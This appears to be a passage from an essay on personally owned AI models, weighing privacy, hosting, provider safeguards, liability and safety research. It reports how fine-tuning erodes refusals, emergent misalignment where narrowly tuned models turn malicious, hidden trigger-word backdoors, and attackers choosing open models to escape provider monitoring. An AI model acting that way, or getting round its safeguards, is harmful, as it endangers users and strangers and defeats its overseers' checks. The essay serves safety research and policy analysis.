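For now, a thief would usually learn more from the training data than from the weights. The permanent log that Gwern proposes would contain the owner's exact words and their dates, with nothing invented. An owner could keep the log encrypted on a disconnected drive between training sessions, but if the model learned continuously, the drive would have to stay connected so that new entries could be added.

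Someone who only wants to ask questions in private can use an unmodified open-weight model in sealed hardware and keep any stored memories in an encrypted file. A thief who copied the model's weights would get nothing that wasn't already public. Privacy alone is therefore a weak argument for personal weights, though it is a good one for private computers.

### Home computers and secured servers

Gwern thinks most people would be safer with a sealed server in a data centre than with a machine at home. He expects AI to make attackers much better at long, multi-step attacks, which few households could defend against. Home machines are also exposed to relatives and thieves. Houses have limited electricity and unreliable internet, and a fire could destroy the machine.

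He is probably right about most people. Someone who forgets to install updates on a home server may be easier to attack than a customer of a company that employs security staff. A sealed server would also protect most users better than the chatbots they use now, whose providers can read their conversations. Customers wouldn't need any technical skill to get this privacy, because their software can check the attestation automatically, but they would have to trust whoever wrote that software.

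Sealed servers might be breached less often than home machines, but a flaw in a widely used chip could expose millions of models at once, while a burglar who breaks into one house gets only one family's model. Using chips from several makers would reduce this risk, though the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors.

The law also treats a model on a home computer differently from one held by a cloud host. Police with a warrant can seize a home computer, but its owner will usually know about it. They could also demand a model from a cloud host, perhaps without the owner's knowledge. If the host can't decrypt the model, it can hand over only encrypted files and records of when the owner connected. A court could still order the host to stop serving a customer. Encryption that keeps out the host's employees would also keep the host from noticing abuse.

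A home machine is still the better choice for a few people. A journalist protecting a source may want a computer with an encrypted disk and no internet connection, even if its model is a year and a half behind. Most people would gain more from a sealed server, as long as they could download an encrypted copy of their weights and keep the key.

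## Safeguards, misuse and responsibility

Many safeguards on shared models work only because a company can watch the model, change it or switch it off. If a host can't read its customers' chats, for example, it can't see that one of them is planning a fraud.

### What a provider can do

Companies train shared models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs that check requests and answers. Raffel notes that open-weight models lack these programs. Someone running a model at home could install one but could just as easily remove it.

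A provider can also compare accounts. Suppose a fraudster uses forty accounts to write letters from forty invented banks. Each letter might look like ordinary business, but the provider could notice that they all ask for payment to the same place. Nobody could spot that pattern if the letters were written on forty private computers. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring.

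When a shared model has a fault, the provider can correct it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The provider can also withdraw the whole model. Raffel counts this as a drawback because companies often retire versions that people rely on, but it is also the surest way to stop people using a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make them install it.

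A company that hosts a customer's adapter keeps all these powers unless it has made the model inaccessible to its own staff. An owner with a copy of the weights at home can avoid all of them.

### How tuning weakens refusals

Further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if nobody intends it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that companies offering fine-tuning don't usually repeat the expensive training that taught the model to refuse, because they assume it will still refuse after being trained on the customer's data.

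Training a model on harmless examples can weaken its safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models that at first refused every harmful request in a standard set. After training on just 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than half of the requests, even when the researchers had picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training.

That experiment changed all the weights, whereas most personal models would change only an adapter. Earlier research found that adapters can weaken refusals too, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, harmless tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 6.5%.

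A florist who never makes dangerous requests of her model may not notice that it has stopped refusing them. This matters more if her teenage son also uses the model, or if it answers messages from strangers who try to trick it.

Some qualities that owners want also make a model less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that tuning a model to be warmer made it easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They reduced the problem by training on conversations in which the user was disagreeable and the assistant stayed kind and calmed things down.

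Shared models that remember their users lose some protection as well. In one test from *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), adding a stored history of an invented user raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.4% to 5.8%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the provider could fix this by changing how the system uses its memories.

### Narrow training with broad effects

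A more surprising failure is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. When they then tested the model on other subjects, it suggested that a user who said she had had enough of her husband hire someone to kill him.

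On eight questions that the researchers had picked because they drew interesting answers, the tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the tuned GPT-4o gave bad answers only 6% of the time.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent behind the examples. Learning to write like an assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code may make a model untrustworthy in other ways.

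*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all strengthened a pattern of activity present before tuning. Blocking that pattern during tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two were significantly worse both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others were worse in one run.

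Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 sets of bad training data, covering subjects such as finance and mathematics as well as code. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and abuse, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

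(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is the share of the possible deterioration that took place. If deceptive answers rose from 50% to 70%, the score would be 0.4. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion weights, so they could not check whether the largest models are the most vulnerable. They also found that, averaged over their models, training on insecure code did not affect answers to the original eight questions, but training on other data did. Smaller models may therefore be vulnerable to training on bad advice but not on insecure code.

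The two newest models tested were also the least affected, which may mean that developers are getting better at preventing the problem. But the tuning method could be applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which may explain why it hardly changed. The other model, Gemma-4-31B, still scored 0.425 for deception.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that simply stopping early would have avoided the problem in five of the seven training runs that went wrong, while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because the model they followed kept improving at its task after it began to misbehave. Repairing a model afterwards may be harder than it first appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) reproduced the misbehaviour, but found that its apparently quick reversal mostly disappeared once they allowed for differences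 in the length of the training answers.

### Whether personal data could do this

None of these experiments used a real person's emails or diaries, so they can't show how often personal data would cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of their 13 sets of bad data, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same questions, and misbehaviour barely rose. This is reassuring because most of what a florist writes to her customers is closer to the good answers than to the bad ones.

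Training a personal model on its owner's tastes may be riskier for people whose tastes are unusual. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on harmless questions about music, architecture and similar subjects, with answers expressing tastes that few people share. The tuned model gave bad answers to 15.9% of the standard test questions. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. Expressing the unpopular tastes mildly, with plenty of explanation, did not remove the problem.

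One reader asked whether the model had become harmful or just contrary. Another replied that the standard questions include requests for practical advice, and a bad answer to one of those can injure someone.

A model may associate unpopular tastes with bad characters because the two often appear together in the text it first learned from. If so, personal models would be least safe for the people whose differences they are meant to preserve. But Woodruff's training data was AI-written and contained only unpopular tastes. Someone who loves ugly buildings also writes about other subjects, which might dilute the effect. They could test this by asking their personal model and its base model the same questions and comparing the answers.

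Removing offensive messages from the training data may not be enough to prevent harmful answers. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that models can give unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating answers after training on data that was acceptable in its original context. For example, a nurse may rightly discuss a patient by name with a colleague, but a model trained on her messages might discuss the patient by name with a neighbour.

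Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, came closer to testing the effects of personal data. They trained reward models, which score answers by how well they match someone's preferences, on the choices of individual users. Personalising these models lowered their scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. The largest drops came with artificial users, while scores stayed mostly stable with data from real people. That is mildly encouraging, but the real data came from five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, which would reveal little about their resentments or private lives.

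### How attackers use AI now

This kind of accidental harm is separate from deliberate misuse, which has grown recently. In September 2026, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes software makers were issuing.

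By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says that, according to the agency, these attacks are cheap largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking software with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other companies' models. The software works faster and more thoroughly than human attackers and costs little to run at scale.

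But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

Some attackers also used shared models, through resold access. The companies behind these models have had trouble controlling their own systems too. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests that summer.

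None of the attacks the NCSC described required a model trained on personal data. The table separates harms that depend on downloadable weights from those that depend on private tuning.

| Harm | Needs downloadable weights? | Needs private tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack using resold access to a closed model | No | No |
| An attack using an open model to avoid a provider's monitoring | Yes | No |
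| A model that stops refusing, or turns malicious, after training on its owner's data | No | Yes |
| Fraud using a stolen copy of someone's personal model | Yes | Yes |

Forbidding people to train models on their own diaries would therefore do little to stop cyberattacks. Keeping the strongest models closed might do more, but it would also leave owners of personal models without a good base model. Advocates of personal models who want people to hold their own weights also have to defend open weights, including their use by people with no interest in personal models.

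The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks company guardrails on AI will fail in the long term. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he argues that few doctors become poisoners, partly because the long training that teaches them how to poison someone also teaches them ethics. AI can give the same advice to people without that training. Companies can make their own models refuse, but they can't control small open models on people's computers. If he is right, society will need better defences whether or not anyone owns a personal model.

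### Who answers for an altered model

New laws on AI safety mostly apply to large developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

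These duties suit a company whose model serves millions of people. They don't cover someone who downloads a model and alters it at home, because hardly any private person meets the $500 million revenue threshold. If the altered model starts giving dangerous advice, these laws don't require its owner to test it or report the incident.

They may also leave out the developer of the base model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, counting both the forward and backward passes. For the main training of Inkling, that gives

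6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

or about a ninth of the threshold. This rough estimate omits post-training, but it suggests that a capable base for personal models can fall below the line.

Ordinary law still applies to owners. A person who uses a model to write fraudulent letters is guilty of fraud, just as if they had written the letters themselves. Responsibility for accidents is harder to assign. Suppose a florist uses her model to answer customers, and one of them reads in a reply that lilies are safe for cats, then loses a cat that ate one.

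The florist could not defend herself by blaming the model, because another California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The customer would still have to show that she was at fault, perhaps because she never checked her model's answers. If the customer sued the developer instead, the developer could argue that the florist's training had changed its product. A court could test that argument by running the same question through the original model with and without her adapter, if she had kept it.

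The customer may also recover less in damages from a private owner than from a large company. This hardly matters for a small loss, but it would if a model's advice had left someone disabled. Lawmakers could require insurance for personal models that deal with the public, as most countries do for cars, without regulating models that only talk to their owners.

### Faults that reach everybody

Everyone who uses a shared model is exposed to the same faults, so its provider can correct a fault for all of them at once. If a fault appeared in one conversation in 100,000, and each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, it would affect 12,000 people every week. The same fault in a personal model would affect only its owner and the people the model interacted with.

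Faults can also be hard to find. Betley and colleagues found that a tuned model may behave normally until a particular word appears. If someone inside a company hid such a fault in a shared model, the model could pass every safety test and still reach more than a billion people. Whoever can correct every copy of a model can also corrupt them all, so central safeguards protect people only while someone trustworthy controls them.

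Faults are easier to discover in a shared model, though, because it has many users. When a fault affects 12,000 people a week, some of them will complain, and the provider can look for a pattern. A private owner might meet the same fault once in a lifetime and dismiss it as an odd answer. Personal models also inherit faults from their base model, so a hidden fault in a popular one could reach millions of owners, and nobody would be able to correct every copy.

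Owners who could refuse updates would be better protected from a bad central decision, but refusing would also leave them with any old faults the updates fix. Software companies face the same problem with security fixes. An owner could wait a few weeks before installing each new version so that others find its faults first, but this works only if most people don't wait.

### Safeguards that survive tuning

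Thinking Machines accepts that the power to shape a model can do harm, and says it is pursuing research that makes models safer "without taking away ownership". Its essay reports no results from this research, but other researchers have made some progress.

Raffel doesn't think anyone can make open models entirely resistant to misuse. He wants to make their safeguards so computationally expensive to remove that misuse is unprofitable. If an attack would earn a criminal $10,000 and altering the model would cost $50,000, the criminal has no reason to try. But weights are easy to copy, so one group could pay the $50,000 and share the altered model with a thousand others, at a cost of $50 each. A government could also pay far more than a criminal. Raffel's approach would deter isolated criminals better than organised ones, though it could also give defenders more time.

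The most promising safeguard is for developers to remove dangerous material from the training data before they release a model, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained without text about dangerous biology in the first stage of training. It reports that these models withstood hostile tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and that harmless tuning on general text left the protection unchanged.

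Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for fifty years would produce about 24 million tokens, less than a tenth of that amount. Ordinary personal training is therefore unlikely to undo this safeguard by accident. The safeguard would also reduce cognitive diversity very little, since few people's outlook depends on knowing how to make a biological weapon.

But removing knowledge can't prevent every kind of harm. A model needs no secret knowledge to deceive or insult people, and attackers need much the same knowledge to break into a computer as defenders need to protect it. A model can also use dangerous information that its user supplies in the prompt.

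Other safeguards are harder to judge. *TamperBench* (2026) says that researchers have tested defences against different attacks and scored them in different ways, so it is hard to tell which works best. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open models. Until such comparisons become routine, a developer's claim that its open model resists tampering will be hard to check.

### Tuning within a provider's limits

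A compromise would let people train their own adapters while a company keeps the weights and sets limits on what the finished model may do. The company could test each adapter before its owner used it, retest it after every update, and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

Research suggests that this need not make the adapters worse. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on the customer's data with the help of a second model that already refused harmful requests. The second model removed harmful prompts from the data and taught the base model to refuse. The trained model gave fewer harmful answers and did the customer's task better. Starting from a base model is also useful for diversity, because base models give more varied answers than post-trained ones.

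Limits can also differ between users. *Palette* (2026) describes a way to loosen a model's refusals for an authorised user in one field while the model still refuses other harmful requests. For example, it could discuss poisons in detail with a toxicologist but refuse to help them build a bomb.

The amount of variety the compromise allowed would depend mainly on what the limits covered. A rule against helping with weapons would leave nearly all differences in outlook untouched, but a rule against offensive opinions could exclude many of the people who most want a model of their own. Woodruff's result creates a problem for a cautious company, because a filter strict enough to remove every risky influence might have to remove unpopular tastes too. The company would do better to judge the finished model's behavior than its owner's individual opinions, especially as data that looks harmless can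 still cause trouble.

Even a fair test of behaviour could reduce variety. The easiest way to avoid emergent misalignment is to stop training early, but Fortier and colleagues found that a model learned an unusual metaphor only after several repetitions. If training stopped at the first sign of misalignment, an adapter might learn its owner's tone but not their strangest ideas.

The company would also need to test the model without reading its owner's private data. It could run the tests inside sealed hardware and receive only the results, which would let it enforce limits while protecting the owner's privacy. But the owner could not have a copy of the weights, because they could train it further, and the test results would then no longer apply to the model they were using.
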